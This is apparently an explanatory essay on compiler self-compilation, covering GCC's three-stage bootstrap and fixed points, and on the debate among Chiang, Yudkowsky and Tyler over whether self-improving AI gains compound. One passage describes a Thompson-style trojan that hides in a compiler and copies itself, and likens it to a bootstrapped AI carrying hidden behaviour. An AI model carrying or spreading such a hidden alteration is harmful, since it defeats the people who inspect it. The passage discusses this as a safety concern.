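# The Self-Optimizing Compiler Argument: One-Time and Compounding Gains in Self-Improving Programs

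## What happens when a compiler compiles itself

The self-optimizing compiler argument is about whether a program that improves programs can keep improving itself. An optimizing compiler translates programs into a form that a computer can run, and makes them faster in the process. Because a compiler is also a program, engineers can run it on its own source code to produce a faster compiler. If they then run the faster compiler on the same source code, they get a bit-for-bit copy of the faster compiler. The science-fiction author Ted Chiang, among others, has used this fact to argue against the idea that a self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) could improve without end. How strongly the fact supports that argument depends on why the compiler stops improving.

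### Source code, machine code and compilers

A processor can carry out only small steps, such as copying a number from one place in memory to another, adding two numbers, or jumping to a different step if a result is zero. Each step has a numeric code, and a program written in these codes is called machine code. Hardly anybody writes machine code by hand. Programmers instead write source code, which is text in a programming language such as C, where a single line like "total = price * quantity" stands for several machine steps. A compiler translates source code into machine code.

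The same source code can be translated into many different pieces of machine code, some of which run faster than others. Suppose a program processes a million orders and, for each one, calculates the same tax rate from the same two numbers. A plain compiler produces machine code that repeats the calculation a million times, while an optimizing compiler produces machine code that does it once, before the first order, and reuses the result. Optimizing compilers apply many such rewrites. None of them may change the program's input-output behaviour, meaning which output it gives for each input, regardless of how long it takes.

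Despite their name, optimizing compilers usually produce code that could be improved. They rely on rules of thumb because finding the fastest possible machine code is infeasible in general.

### Compile speed and code quality

A compiler can be good in two ways. Compile speed is how fast the compiler itself runs, and code quality is how fast or small its output programs are. A programmer building a video game notices compile speed while waiting for the compiler to finish, and the players notice code quality every time they play.

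The speed of a compiler is easy to confuse with the speed of the code it produces, since both affect how long someone waits for a computer. In *Gems of Corrado Böhm*, the logician Henk Barendregt (2020) distinguishes a compiling function from a compiler, and most of what follows relies on this distinction. The function pairs each source program with machine code. The compiler is a program that computes this function, and two compilers can compute the same function at very different speeds. Barendregt points out that the efficiency of the resulting code depends only on the function, while the compiler's speed depends on the program that computes the function.

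Moving an unaltered compiler to a computer that is twice as fast halves compile time, but the compiler produces the same machine code.

Code quality does affect compile speed, though, one generation later. A compiler is itself compiled by an earlier compiler, and it runs faster when the earlier one produces better code. Compile speed doesn't affect code quality in return, because a compiler that finishes in half the time still produces the same code.

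### An example with numbers

Suppose a team has an old compiler, C0, and writes the source code, S, for a new compiler with better optimizations. S is only text, so the team uses C0 to translate it into machine code that a computer can run.

C0 compiles S to produce C1. C1 applies all the new optimizations to the programs it compiles, so they run twice as fast as programs that C0 compiles. But C0 compiled C1 without those optimizations, so C1 itself is slow and takes 10 minutes to compile S.

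The team then runs C1 on S, a step called self-compilation or bootstrapping. Ten minutes later they have C2. It does exactly what C1 does, since it comes from the same source code, but its machine code was generated with the new optimizations. C2 therefore runs twice as fast as C1 and compiles S in 5 minutes.

Another round of compilation brings no further speedup. The team runs C2 on S and gets C3, which is identical to C2 and so also takes 5 minutes.

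The table adds a test program, say a small weather simulation, to keep the two quantities apart.

| Compiler | Translated by | Time to compile S | Running time of the simulation it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | (already there) | 8 minutes | 60 seconds |
| C1 | C0 | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| C2 | C1 | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| C3 | C2 | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |

(C0's 8 minutes have no bearing on the rest. An old compiler can easily be quicker than its replacement, because it attempts fewer optimizations.)

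Code quality improves once, between C0 and C1, because of the optimizations the team wrote into S. Compile speed then doubles once, between C1 and C2, when those same optimizations are applied to the compiler itself. Self-compilation adds no new optimizations. The exact factor of two is a simplification, since optimizations help some programs more than others. The gain on a compiler's own source code might be much smaller, but the process would still stop at C2.

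### Why the process stops

S describes a compiling function F, where F(p) is the machine code that a compiler following S produces from a source program p. The proof has four steps.

1. C0 translates S correctly, so C1 behaves as S prescribes. It computes F.
2. The team runs C1 on S. The output is C2, so C2 = F(S).
3. F preserves input-output behaviour, so F(S) also behaves as S prescribes. C2 computes F, just as C1 does, though perhaps faster.
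4. The team runs C2 on S. The output is C3, so C3 = F(S), which is C2.

Every further round gives F(S) again. C2 is a fixed point, meaning that it outputs an identical copy of itself when it compiles its own source. The four steps don't involve running times, so the result is the same whether C2 is twice or a hundred times as fast as C1.

C1 is usually a different program from C2, because C0 computes a different function, F0, and C1 is F0(S). C0 affects only C1, so a team that started from another correct old compiler would get a different C1 but the same C2.

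The proof also holds if C2 optimizes poorly. A compiler with three weak optimizations reaches its fixed point in as few rounds as one with three hundred, so reaching it doesn't show that no further improvements are possible. Each round applies the same function to the same text, and S contains no instruction to look for optimizations that its programmers left out.

For this argument to hold, C0 must translate S correctly and S must describe a correct compiler, or steps 1 and 3 fail. The compiler must also be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A compiler that writes the time of day into its output, or makes some choices at random, can produce a C3 that differs from C2 without being any better. Finally, S and the compiler's settings must stay the same from C1 onwards.

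The remaining assumption is that the compiler has no time limit on its search for better code. If a compiler instead tries variants for ten seconds and keeps the fastest, a faster copy of it tries more variants in that time and may find better machine code. Compile speed then affects code quality, and step 4 no longer holds. Some real optimizers break the assumptions, but an ordinary compiler satisfies them closely enough that engineers rely on the result for quality control.

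### The fixed point as a test

The GNU Compiler Collection, or GCC, is a widely used free compiler. When it is built from source on the kind of machine where it will run, the default procedure is a three-stage bootstrap. According to *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's manual, the compiler already on the machine builds the first copy, which builds a second, which builds a third. The developers usually call the existing compiler stage 0, so stages 0 to 3 correspond to C0 to C3. The build procedure then compares stages 2 and 3 because, according to the manual, GCC should produce the same files "regardless of how it itself was compiled", which is the fixed-point result.

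The third stage provides a check. If stages 2 and 3 differ, one of the assumptions has failed, and the worrying possibility is that it was the assumption of correctness. According to GCC's installation manual, a mismatch normally means the stage 2 compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly. GCC's developers call this a "potentially serious bug" and ask users to investigate and report it.

Users do run into bootstrap comparison failures. One person building GCC 4.8.4 posted part of a build log to a GCC mailing list (GCC, 2015). The build stopped with the message "Bootstrap comparison failure!" and a list of sixteen differing files. Two other files, which hold checksums judging by their names, also differed but only triggered warnings. *Comparing stages 2 and 3* (Trofimovich, 2020) describes another such failure in a pre-release of version 11, which is also recorded in the project's bug tracker.

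Two compiler outputs can differ and both be correct, so the proof has to assume determinism separately from correctness. In a 2001 message to a GCC mailing list, a programmer described repeated comparison failures on AIX, IBM's version of Unix, even though the compiler never produced incorrect code there. In the programmer's example, one copy of the output had a duplicate entry in a table where the other copy reused the existing entry. The programmer attributed this to something non-deterministic in the compiler but had not found the cause.

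The comparison also ignores debugging information, which compilers can attach to machine code to help programmers trace a fault to a line of source, but which doesn't affect how the compiler runs. In its usual configuration, the GCC build produces stage 2 without this information and strips it from stage 3 before comparing the two. On a few systems, the files always appear different for reasons unrelated to the compiler's correctness, so the developers tell users of those systems to turn the comparison off.

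The speed gain between C1 and C2 is also part of why GCC's instructions recommend the full bootstrap, since the finished compiler may perform better. When the existing compiler is itself a version of GCC, the default settings produce stage 1 without optimization, so stage 1 is slower than necessary and stage 2 has more to gain. Stage 3 adds no further speed, and GCC has a build option that stops after stage 2 and skips the comparison. The time saved matters on slow hardware. A user of MacPorts, a system for installing free software on Apple computers, reported that GCC 7 took about five days to compile on a 400 MHz machine. The user, eiked, argued in *gcc compiles should only be two stage (not three)* that MacPorts didn't need the third stage. That is right as far as speed goes, but skipping the third stage also means losing the comparison as a test of the compiler.

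GCC also has an optional fourth stage for working around a faulty old compiler. Suppose C0 makes mistakes when it translates S. Then C1 doesn't quite compute F, and its output C2 may differ from F(S). If C2 does differ but still behaves as S prescribes, then C3 and C4 are both F(S), so stages 3 and 4 match even though stages 2 and 3 don't. The process reaches the same fixed point one round late because it needs the extra round to remove the old compiler's errors.

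### Where self-compilation came from

The idea is about as old as the compiler. In *Digital Computers*, his doctoral thesis at ETH Zürich, the engineer Corrado Böhm (1954) asked how far a computer could work out its own instructions from the formulas that express a method of calculation. He called this automatic programming and proposed to do it in two phases. The computer first turns the formulas into coded instructions, then carries them out. Programmers now call these phases compile time and run time.

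Corrado Böhm completed his PhD thesis in late 1951, three years before its publication, according to Sestoft's *Corrado Böhm's PhD, a translation* (2016). The 46-page thesis describes a computer, a programming language for it and a compiler, which Sestoft considers the first written in the language it compiles. Engineers could have built the computer, but nobody did, according to lecture slides on the history of compilers from the IT University of Copenhagen (2014). Böhm didn't discuss using self-compilation to speed up the compiler. Barendregt works out that step and credits Böhm with making it possible. It turns a slow compiler that produces fast programs into one that also runs fast.

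Self-compilation was in practical use by 1962, when Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for LISP in LISP itself. In place of C0 they used an interpreter, a program that runs source code step by step without translating it first. In a memo quoted in tagbody's *The First Lisp Compiler*, Hart and Levin estimated that compiled code ran about 40 times as fast as interpreted code. They ran the compiler's source code, S, in the interpreter and gave it S as input. An interpreter running S computes F, however slowly, so the first output was already F(S). By their estimate, this single round made the compiler about 40 times faster, and by the proof above, a second round would have gained nothing.

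The British mathematician I. J. Good described machines improving machines on a much larger scale in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind, in a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which a system produces successors that are better at producing successors. That is a stricter condition than each successor being better at something. C2 is better than C1 because it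 does the same work in half the time, but the compiler it produces is no better than C2 itself.

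## The argument from compilers to self-improving AI

One argument against Good's intelligence explosion starts from a compiler that speeds itself up once and then stops improving. Ted Chiang's New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021) uses this example to question whether an AI could keep making itself smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected an intelligence explosion, had used the same example in November 2008 to explain which programs would not cause one. Chiang and Yudkowsky agree about compilers but disagree about how much a self-improving AI would resemble one.

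### How the example entered the debate

Ten years before he wrote about compilers that stop improving themselves, Yudkowsky was asking where an AI's self-improvement would stall. In September 1998, the economist Robin Hanson argued to him that growth comes mainly from many small improvements, and asked why an AI working on itself should find a long run of large, easy ones. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that each gain in intelligence either adds enough efficiency to keep the process going or doesn't, so he expected sudden jumps separated by bottlenecks. He guessed that the first bottleneck would come after the program had optimized its own code and before it reached human intelligence.

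Soon afterwards, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave the phrase "self-optimizing compiler" a more hopeful meaning. It made such a compiler one stage in a plan for building an AI that redesigns itself, and credited the idea to Dan Clemmensen. The compiler would do far more than GCC does. It would work out a program's logic and translate it freely between programming languages and machine code, so it could understand and optimize its own source code. Yudkowsky expected programs at this stage to reach "a superbly optimized design", perhaps with some new tricks, but not a wholly new design.

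In a November 2008 blog essay on why a self-improving mind might gain ability in sudden jumps, Yudkowsky considered running an ordinary optimizing compiler on itself again and again, and explained why this fails. A compiler doesn't understand what a program is for, so it can't replace the program's input-output behaviour with something better. Its changes to itself therefore leave it no better at making further changes. He was warning readers not to expect an explosion from every program that modifies itself, though he still expected one from some. The following month, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that an AI past a certain point in its development would improve itself until it came close to the limits of its hardware.

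The example also circulated outside that debate. Gershkovich (2011), in *does any working seed ai exist*, asked on a programmers' question-and-answer site whether anyone had built a "seed AI", a program that can redesign itself to become more intelligent. One answer quoted Wikipedia's article on the subject, which called self-compilation "a very limited one step self-improvement". Gershkovich replied that a program able to repeat the step five, ten or twenty times would be enough. Much of the same wording appears in The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015), which also says that an optimized compiler will never find an optimization that earlier versions missed.

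Chiang turned the example into an argument against an intelligence explosion. He calls compilers "a useful precedent" for thinking about one because they are programs that generate other programs and often optimize them. His CompilerZero, CompilerOne and CompilerTwo correspond to C0, C1 and C2, and he stresses that they do not lead to a series of ever better compilers.

### Tyler's claim to have made the point first

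Tim Tyler, a writer on machine intelligence who had worked on programming tools, says he reached the argument before Yudkowsky. In their dispute in the comments under *What I Think, If Not Why*, Tyler objected that a self-improving AI might be able to improve only some of its parts and then have nothing left to do. For example, it might learn to speed up loops, the parts of a program that repeat, by removing unnecessary conditions. Applying this to all its own code would make it faster, but it would have improved in only one limited way.

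Yudkowsky answered that he had already made "that exact point" with self-optimizing compilers. He supposed that Tyler had read it, forgotten it and then thought the idea was his own. Tyler replied that his own essay on the subject dated from February 3 and Yudkowsky's from November 25.

Tyler's essay, *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, mostly argues that the explosion has already begun, because people and machines together form an intelligent system that modifies itself. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and programs also do a good deal of programming, such as refactoring (rearranging code to make it easier to read or change without altering what it does). Tyler expects machines to take over more of this work while people review the results less and less often, so he sees no reason for a sudden jump when people drop out. In a video synopsis with the same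 title, he adds compiling to the programming tasks that machines perform. Neither version covers what happens when a compiler compiles itself a second time.

Tyler agreed with Yudkowsky that he had "never mentioned self-optimizing compilers" and said he preferred refactoring as an example. Programmers can refactor a changing program repeatedly, but they can't compile a compiled program very many times.

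The only evidence for the February date is Tyler's own statement. If it is right, he was the first to claim that machines are already improving themselves gradually, but not the first to make the compiler argument. His loop example makes much the same point as that argument, but he posted it after Yudkowsky's November essay, though he said he had made the point on the site before. It hardly matters whether either man took it from the other, because anyone who had watched GCC build itself could have seen that the third stage matched the second.

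### The argument step by step

Nobody in this debate set the argument out as a list of premises. Written that way, the case against endless self-improvement is:

1. An optimizing compiler preserves the input-output behaviour of every program it translates.
2. When it translates its own source code, the new copy therefore does what the old copy did, and can differ only in its speed or its use of memory.
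3. A second pass therefore adds nothing, because the new copy turns the same source code into the same machine code.
4. A self-improving AI is like a compiler in the relevant respect.
5. The AI's gains from improving itself therefore stop too.

The first three steps restate the fixed-point proof. They hold for a correct, deterministic compiler with unchanging source code and no time limit on its search. Yudkowsky noted that a compiler that runs out of time is an exception, and estimated that the extra gains would be small. None of the three writers otherwise disputes these steps, so the conclusion depends on premise 4, especially on what "the relevant respect" is.

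Chiang names two similarities between compilers and self-improving AIs. Both generate programs, and both often try to make those programs more efficient. Neither similarity explains why a compiler stops improving at C2. C3 is identical to C2 because the compiler preserves behaviour and S stays the same. If the team spends a month adding new optimizations to S, the next compiler will produce better code, and the team can repeat this the month after. These compilers all generate and optimize programs too, but the improvement continues past C2. An AI could therefore share both similarities with compilers without reaching a fixed point.

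Premise 4 would support the conclusion if it meant that an AI can't change its method of finding improvements, because the AI would then be limited to the improvements its original method could find. But people who expect an explosion imagine an AI that rewrites its own source code, including the code that looks for improvements. They would reject the premise, and the compiler proof doesn't support it, because the proof applies only when the source code stays fixed. Chiang needs another reason to think an AI would face the same restriction.

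In the 2008 discussion, a commenter replying to Tyler argued that an AI would need a general ability to learn in order to work out how to speed up loops, so it wouldn't stop at loops. A compiler can speed up loops because a programmer wrote the rule into it, and it can't find others. An AI that discovered the rule would still have the ability it used to discover it. The commenter conceded that later discoveries might be harder to make and worth less, in which case the gains could still run out, but for a different reason from the compiler's.

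Another commenter in the same discussion used compilers as a base rate. The commenter wrote that an AI that can modify itself, as a self-optimizing compiler can, doesn't take off by default, and asked why we shouldn't predict that no AI will. One reply was that the first AI to take off would probably be one designed to improve itself, and that many people already wanted to build one. That makes ordinary compilers a poor sample, since nobody designs them to find new optimizations. But the reply doesn't show that the people who want to build such an AI would succeed.

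### What follows from the example

The most modest conclusion is that compilers do not make compounding gains by optimizing themselves. The proof establishes this for ordinary compilers, and everyone in the debate accepts it.

A stronger claim is that speed gains alone do not compound in any program. Yudkowsky's explanation of why compilers stop improving themselves relies on this claim, apart from his exception for searches with a time limit, and Tyler's loop example also suggests it. Chiang argues for it directly by imagining an AI that is as capable as an average human programmer but runs a hundred times faster, so it does a century of work in a year. At a thousand lines of code per day of work, it could almost write Windows XP, which reportedly had 45 million lines. But creating a smarter AI would take a major research breakthrough, which an average programmer might never make, even with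 unlimited time.

This is a good reason not to equate speed with intelligence, but it is less convincing for an AI that starts out as a capable researcher. Such an AI might already be making discoveries, which a faster copy would make sooner. Chiang replies that even very good researchers seldom make repeated breakthroughs in isolation. James Watson and Francis Crick remained active for decades after their 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, but other people made the major breakthroughs that followed, including the methods for sequencing and copying DNA. He doubts that AI versions of Watson and Crick running at a hundred times normal speed would have done as well as the world's molecular biologists.

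That objection applies to a lone AI. A large population of AIs could share results as scientists do, and Chiang allows that it could "possibly" produce an explosion. He thinks it might take billions of human-equivalent AIs to match the human race's output, since only a small fraction of any population becomes scientists. The estimate assumes that developers couldn't copy an AI that turned out to be a good physicist. If they could, they wouldn't need to create thousands of AIs to find each good physicist.

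None of Yudkowsky, Tyler and Chiang draws the strongest conclusion, that no program's self-improvement compounds. Yudkowsky expected the opposite. Tyler thinks that people and machines are already improving each other at an accelerating rate, with machines doing a growing share of the work. Chiang also believes in recursive self-improvement, but at the level of human civilization, where each generation uses existing tools to invent more powerful ones. His example is calculus, which helped Newton but helped later mathematicians more, because they could build on it. He differs from Tyler mainly in thinking that people will keep doing the inventing for the foreseeable future.

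Some critics came closer to the strongest conclusion. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that the claim that an AI could learn and improve itself indefinitely had come to be called "the bootstrap fallacy", and that attempts to build such a system had failed for half a century. Those failures are evidence about the programs people had tried. They are unrelated to the compiler proof and can't rule out a program that nobody had yet built.

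### Chiang's two further reasons

Chiang says he hasn't proved an intelligence explosion impossible, and he doubts anyone could. He compares Good's argument with one by St. Anselm, who held in the eleventh century that God must exist because the greatest imaginable being would be less great if it did not exist. A critic can reject Anselm's argument without proving there is no God. Similarly, Chiang wants to show that Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is no reason to believe that anyone can build one.

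Compilers help with this limited aim because they are a counterexample to the idea that a program able to improve programs must be able to improve itself without end. Good, however, assumed a machine that can design better machines, and a compiler can't design anything. Chiang gives two further reasons for thinking that the comparison is still relevant to AI.

He first argues that compilers have improved enormously since the 1960s and that human programmers made all the improvements. That is broadly fair, although researchers had also built programs that search for new optimizations automatically. But it adds little to premise 1, because a compiler doesn't edit its source code, so new optimizations had to come from outside it. Programmers also kept finding improvements for decades, which shows that a compiler's fixed point is far from the best possible compiler.

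People on the other side of the debate had already pointed out that humans wrote the improvements. When Tyler described the history of refactoring tools as thousands or even millions of tiny steps, a commenter in the 2008 discussion answered that machines hadn't written the code for any of them. If machines could write that code faster than people, the commenter said, their self-improvement would look different. The commenter and Chiang are both right that people did most of the work, but that doesn't show that the work requires a person.

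Chiang's other reason is that general-purpose programs are harder to optimize. The more a programmer knows about how people will use a program, the better the programmer can optimize it. The compiler for Halide, a programming language solely for image processing, can produce machine code as good as or better than a human expert's because it handles such a narrow range of programs. But it can't compile itself, since Halide lacks features that a compiler needs. A compiler that compiles itself must be written in a general-purpose language, and general-purpose compilers have trouble matching human experts. Chiang thinks an AI would face the same trade-off, because a program that must cope with anything is harder to optimize than one that handles only chess positions. He argues that an explosion would require optimizing for generality with "essentially no limit".

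The trade-off is real for compilers, but applying it to an intelligence explosion has two problems. First, an explosion requires improvement far beyond human ability, not limitless improvement, and Yudkowsky himself expected hardware to impose a limit. Second, an AI only has to become better at AI research to speed up its own development, and that is a much narrower target than every possible task. Chiang could fairly respond that research is unusually open-ended, since its most valuable ideas are ones nobody has seen before. That would make the target harder to optimize for than chess, though still not as broad as he suggests.

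His description of AI is also out of date. He wrote in 2021 that even the programs designed for several games accepted an extremely narrow range of inputs. Developers have since built language models that answer questions on almost any subject, and have improved them without knowing in advance what people would ask. This shows that developers can raise general ability without first narrowing the task, though it doesn't establish how far that ability can rise.

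### Replies to the compiler passage

*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, an online response to Chiang, calls compilers "quite a good analogy" but argues that he misinterprets bootstrapping. It raises the danger of a Thompson-style trojan, named after the computer scientist Ken Thompson. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds hidden instructions to certain programs and copies the alteration into every new version of itself, even though the source code looks clean. The writer sees a similar danger in a bootstrapped AI, because nobody can realistically work out everything that a program's machine code will do.

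This is a serious safety concern. GCC's comparison of stages 2 and 3 wouldn't reveal such an alteration, since both copies would contain it. But the alteration isn't a counterexample to Chiang's argument, because the altered compiler stops improving just as an unaltered one does.

The same writer's other objections bear more on whether gains stop. Chiang had asked why anyone should believe that a person with an IQ of 300 could raise another person's from 300 to 350. The writer replies that a rise from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, and that fifty such steps would be enough. But they would be enough only if the later steps remain possible. In self-compilation, the first step succeeds and the next one fails, so the ease of one step doesn't show that later steps are possible.

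A stronger objection concerns computing power, which the writer considers the main means of making AI more intelligent. Chiang doubted that there were many good candidates for an "intelligence knob" that someone could turn without understanding how an intelligent system works. The writer replies that computing power is one, because machine-learning models can use as much of it as people provide and developers needn't understand the resulting networks. Extra speed doesn't improve the code that an ordinary compiler produces. But if a learning system gets better at its task with more computing power, and that task includes making more efficient learning systems, then greater speed can lead to greater ability. How far this goes depends on how much each gain adds to the next.

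## One-time, converging and compounding gains

A compiler that translates itself makes a one-time gain, an improvement that leads to no further improvement. C2 is twice as fast as C1, but C3 is no faster than C2. A program could also make converging gains, a series of ever smaller improvements whose total has a finite limit. An intelligence explosion would require compounding gains, where each improvement adds to the ability to make the next, so that growth is exponential or faster, though all three kinds of gain can begin with the same impressive first step.

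### A compiler that runs out of time

The fixed-point proof doesn't apply to a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every optimization, because a faster copy may find speedups that the original missed. In his November 2008 essay, Yudkowsky estimated how much such a compiler could gain.

Suppose the original compiler runs at speed 1 and finds enough speedups to make its next copy 20% faster. That copy runs at speed 1.2, so it gets through 1.2 times as much of the search in the same time. If speedups are equally common throughout the search, it finds speedups worth 1.2 × 20%, or 24%. Each round starts again from the same source code, so the 24% is relative to speed 1, and the next copy runs at speed 1.24.

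If s(n) is the speed after n rounds and s(0) = 1, the rule for getting from one round to the next is s(n+1) = 1 + k·s(n), with k = 0.2. The first three rounds are:

- s(1) = 1 + k = 1.2
- s(2) = 1 + k + k² = 1.24
- s(3) = 1 + k + k² + k³ = 1.248

The gains are 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, so each is a fifth of the one before. To find the limit, let s be the speed at which another round changes nothing. Then s = 1 + k·s, so s = 1/(1 − k). For k = 0.2 this is 1.25, so the compiler never becomes more than 25% faster than it was at the start.

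The feedback factor k is how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces. Other values of k give very different results.

| k | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.248 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.999 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.439 | 6.86 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | none |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.125 | 171 | none |

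When k is below one, the speed converges to a limit. When k is exactly one, every round adds the same amount, so the speed grows linearly without limit. When k is above one, each gain is larger than the last and growth is exponential. The early rounds are a poor guide to which case applies. After three rounds, the compiler with k = 0.9 has reached a speed of 3.4 and the one with k = 1 has reached 4, but the first will never pass 10.

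The first gain and k happen to be equal in this example, but they are separate quantities. C2's first gain was a doubling, compared with 20% here, yet its k was zero because the extra speed brought no new optimizations. In general, a first gain of g leads to a total gain of g/(1 − k). A first gain of 20% with k = 0.9 eventually adds 200%, twice what C2 gained.

The equation assumes that twice as much searching finds twice as much speedup, which Yudkowsky himself called unrealistic. A sensible search tries the most promising optimizations first, so later ones are usually worth less, and k falls as the compiler speeds up. Once a copy is fast enough to finish the search, k drops to zero and the compiler has an ordinary fixed point. k also cannot stay above one forever, since no compiler can become infinitely fast. The table shows only what happens while k stays roughly constant.

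Yudkowsky took the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. Each step before the last brought k closer to one, and the neutron level rose and then levelled off, as the speed does in the first three rows of the table. The final step raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

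How fast the neutron level in a reactor grows also depends on how long each round of fission takes. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile appeared after a delay, and without them k would have been below one. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### One bond or many

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay from December 2008, Yudkowsky compared a self-optimizing compiler to a friend who earns $100,000 a year, spends it all, and then buys a single bond. Persuaded to try compound interest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and plans to spend the $500 as well. Total earnings after t years are $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t, so they still grow linearly. The friend protests that money already earned has increased future earnings, which is true, but the increase has happened only once.

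C2's extra speed is like the $500. It is useful every time C2 compiles something, but C2 doesn't use the time it saves to look for new optimizations.

The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. At the same 5% interest, annual income would rise by $5 every year, however rich the friend became. Investing 0.1% of all earnings would create a feedback loop, but an extremely weak one. Finally, the friend proposes to start with $100,000 in bonds and reinvest 80% of the coupons. The investment then grows by 4% a year, with gains of $4,000 in the first year, $4,160 in the second and $4,326 in the third. Each gain is 1.04 times the last, so k is 1.04 for a round of one year.

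This 4% compounds because the friend keeps the original investment and adds to it. The time-limited compiler starts every round from the same source code and has to find most of the same speedups again, so its 20% doesn't compound.

Yudkowsky expressed the difference with differential equations, where dy/dt is the rate at which a quantity y grows over time t, a and C are constants, and y₀ is the starting value.

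| Equation | Solution | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| dy/dt = a | y = y₀ + a·t | Linear |
| dy/dt = a·y | y = y₀·e^(a·t) | Exponential |
| dy/dt = e^y | y = −ln(C − t) | Infinite at time C |

In the first equation, y has no effect on its own growth, as when the friend spends every coupon. In the second, growth is proportional to y, as when the friend reinvests. The third describes much stronger feedback, which Yudkowsky illustrated with computer chips.

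Exponential growth is not always dramatic. The computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in 2018, on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without making its owner suddenly rich.

### Adding a windfall

Yudkowsky tests for a feedback loop by adding a windfall and seeing whether growth speeds up. Suppose the friend unexpectedly receives $10,000. If the friend buys a $100 bond every year regardless, the windfall makes no lasting difference to income. If the friend invests half of any money that comes in, the windfall raises annual income by $250.

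An ordinary compiler fails the test, because a faster computer doesn't change the code it produces.

Chip design is harder to classify. For decades, computing power had doubled about every 18 months, a trend that Yudkowsky called Moore's Law. According to Yudkowsky, Tim Tyler held that this progress was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler replied that he hadn't put it that way but was happy to defend the view. Yudkowsky imagined giving engineers at the chip maker Intel sealed computers from ten years in the future, or limiting them to computers from ten years in the past. He guessed that the doubling time would change only to about 17 months in the first case and 19 in the second. He had never worked at Intel, though, and invited corrections from anyone who had.

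A former Intel engineer called Jed guessed in the comments that computers from ten years ahead would make chip design cycles hundreds of times faster. Engineers check a chip's timing with physically realistic simulations, and better simulations let them design with smaller safety margins. Jed thought that progress was roughly proportional to computing power. His estimate left out any speedup in developing the manufacturing process, because much of that work consists of physical experiments. Manufacturing limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so faster design wouldn't directly allow more complex chips. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea Intel depended so heavily on simulation.

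Both men were guessing, but Jed knew the work, and his account suggests that the loop was strong in design and much weaker in manufacturing. Tyler raised a different problem with the test. Giving better computers to Intel alone would miss part of the loop, because people elsewhere also use Intel's chips to write software and design equipment that Intel then uses.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

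Yudkowsky then supposed that the engineers were simulated minds running on the chips they designed. Everyone else they depended on, including customers and investors, would run on the same chips, and robots would speed up to match. He didn't think this was realistic, but the scenario removes every part of the process that runs at a fixed speed.

Suppose chip speed doubles after every 18 months of the engineers' own working time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The engineers then run twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, and the one after that takes 4.5. All the doublings together take 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months.

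The equation dy/dt = e^y describes a smooth version of the same process. Here y is the working time that the engineers have experienced, in suitable units, and e^y is the speed of their chips. Because the engineers run on those chips, e^y is also the rate at which they experience time. Solving the equation gives a chip speed of 1/(C − t), where C is a constant. If C = 1, the speed is 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and 1,000 at time 0.999. Real computers can't reach infinite speed, so the equation must stop being accurate before time C.

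The simulated engineers easily pass the windfall test. Chips from six doublings ahead would be 2⁶ = 64 times as fast, so engineers running on them would immediately make progress 64 times as fast by the calendar. A problem that stalled chip technology for ten years of their working time would delay it by about eight calendar weeks.

The idea is older than Yudkowsky's essay. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits Ray Solomonoff with a 1985 version in which the first doubling takes two years and the speed becomes infinite after four. Hans Moravec later showed that speed need not grow exponentially from one generation of machines to the next to become infinite in a finite time. It is enough for speed to grow with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth 400 times,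 but not for it to grow only in proportion to that number, so that the tenth is ten times as fast and the twentieth twenty times.

Speed alone can therefore compound if the whole research process runs on the system it speeds up, even if none of the simulated engineers becomes smarter. This is a counterexample to the claim that no program's speed gains can compound, but it doesn't affect the proof about ordinary compilers, because a compiler doesn't do research.

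The condition that everything speeds up is hard to meet. Suppose a tenth of the original 18 months is spent building a factory, and this step always takes 1.8 calendar months. Each doubling then takes at least 1.8 months, however fast the engineers become. Growth settles into an ordinary exponential, about ten times as fast as before.

Ord calls the length of one round its generation time and proves that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is very unlikely in practice. But even with a fixed generation time, growth could still be faster than exponential if each round multiplied ability by more than the last.

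### When improvements get harder

The simulated engineers double chip speed with the same amount of work every time. In most research, the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more effort. Economists have a model that allows for this, which researchers now apply to AI. If A is the level of AI software and E is the effort that goes into improving it, then

growth rate of A = E^λ · A^(−β)

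The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers increases the growth rate. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate for a given effort.

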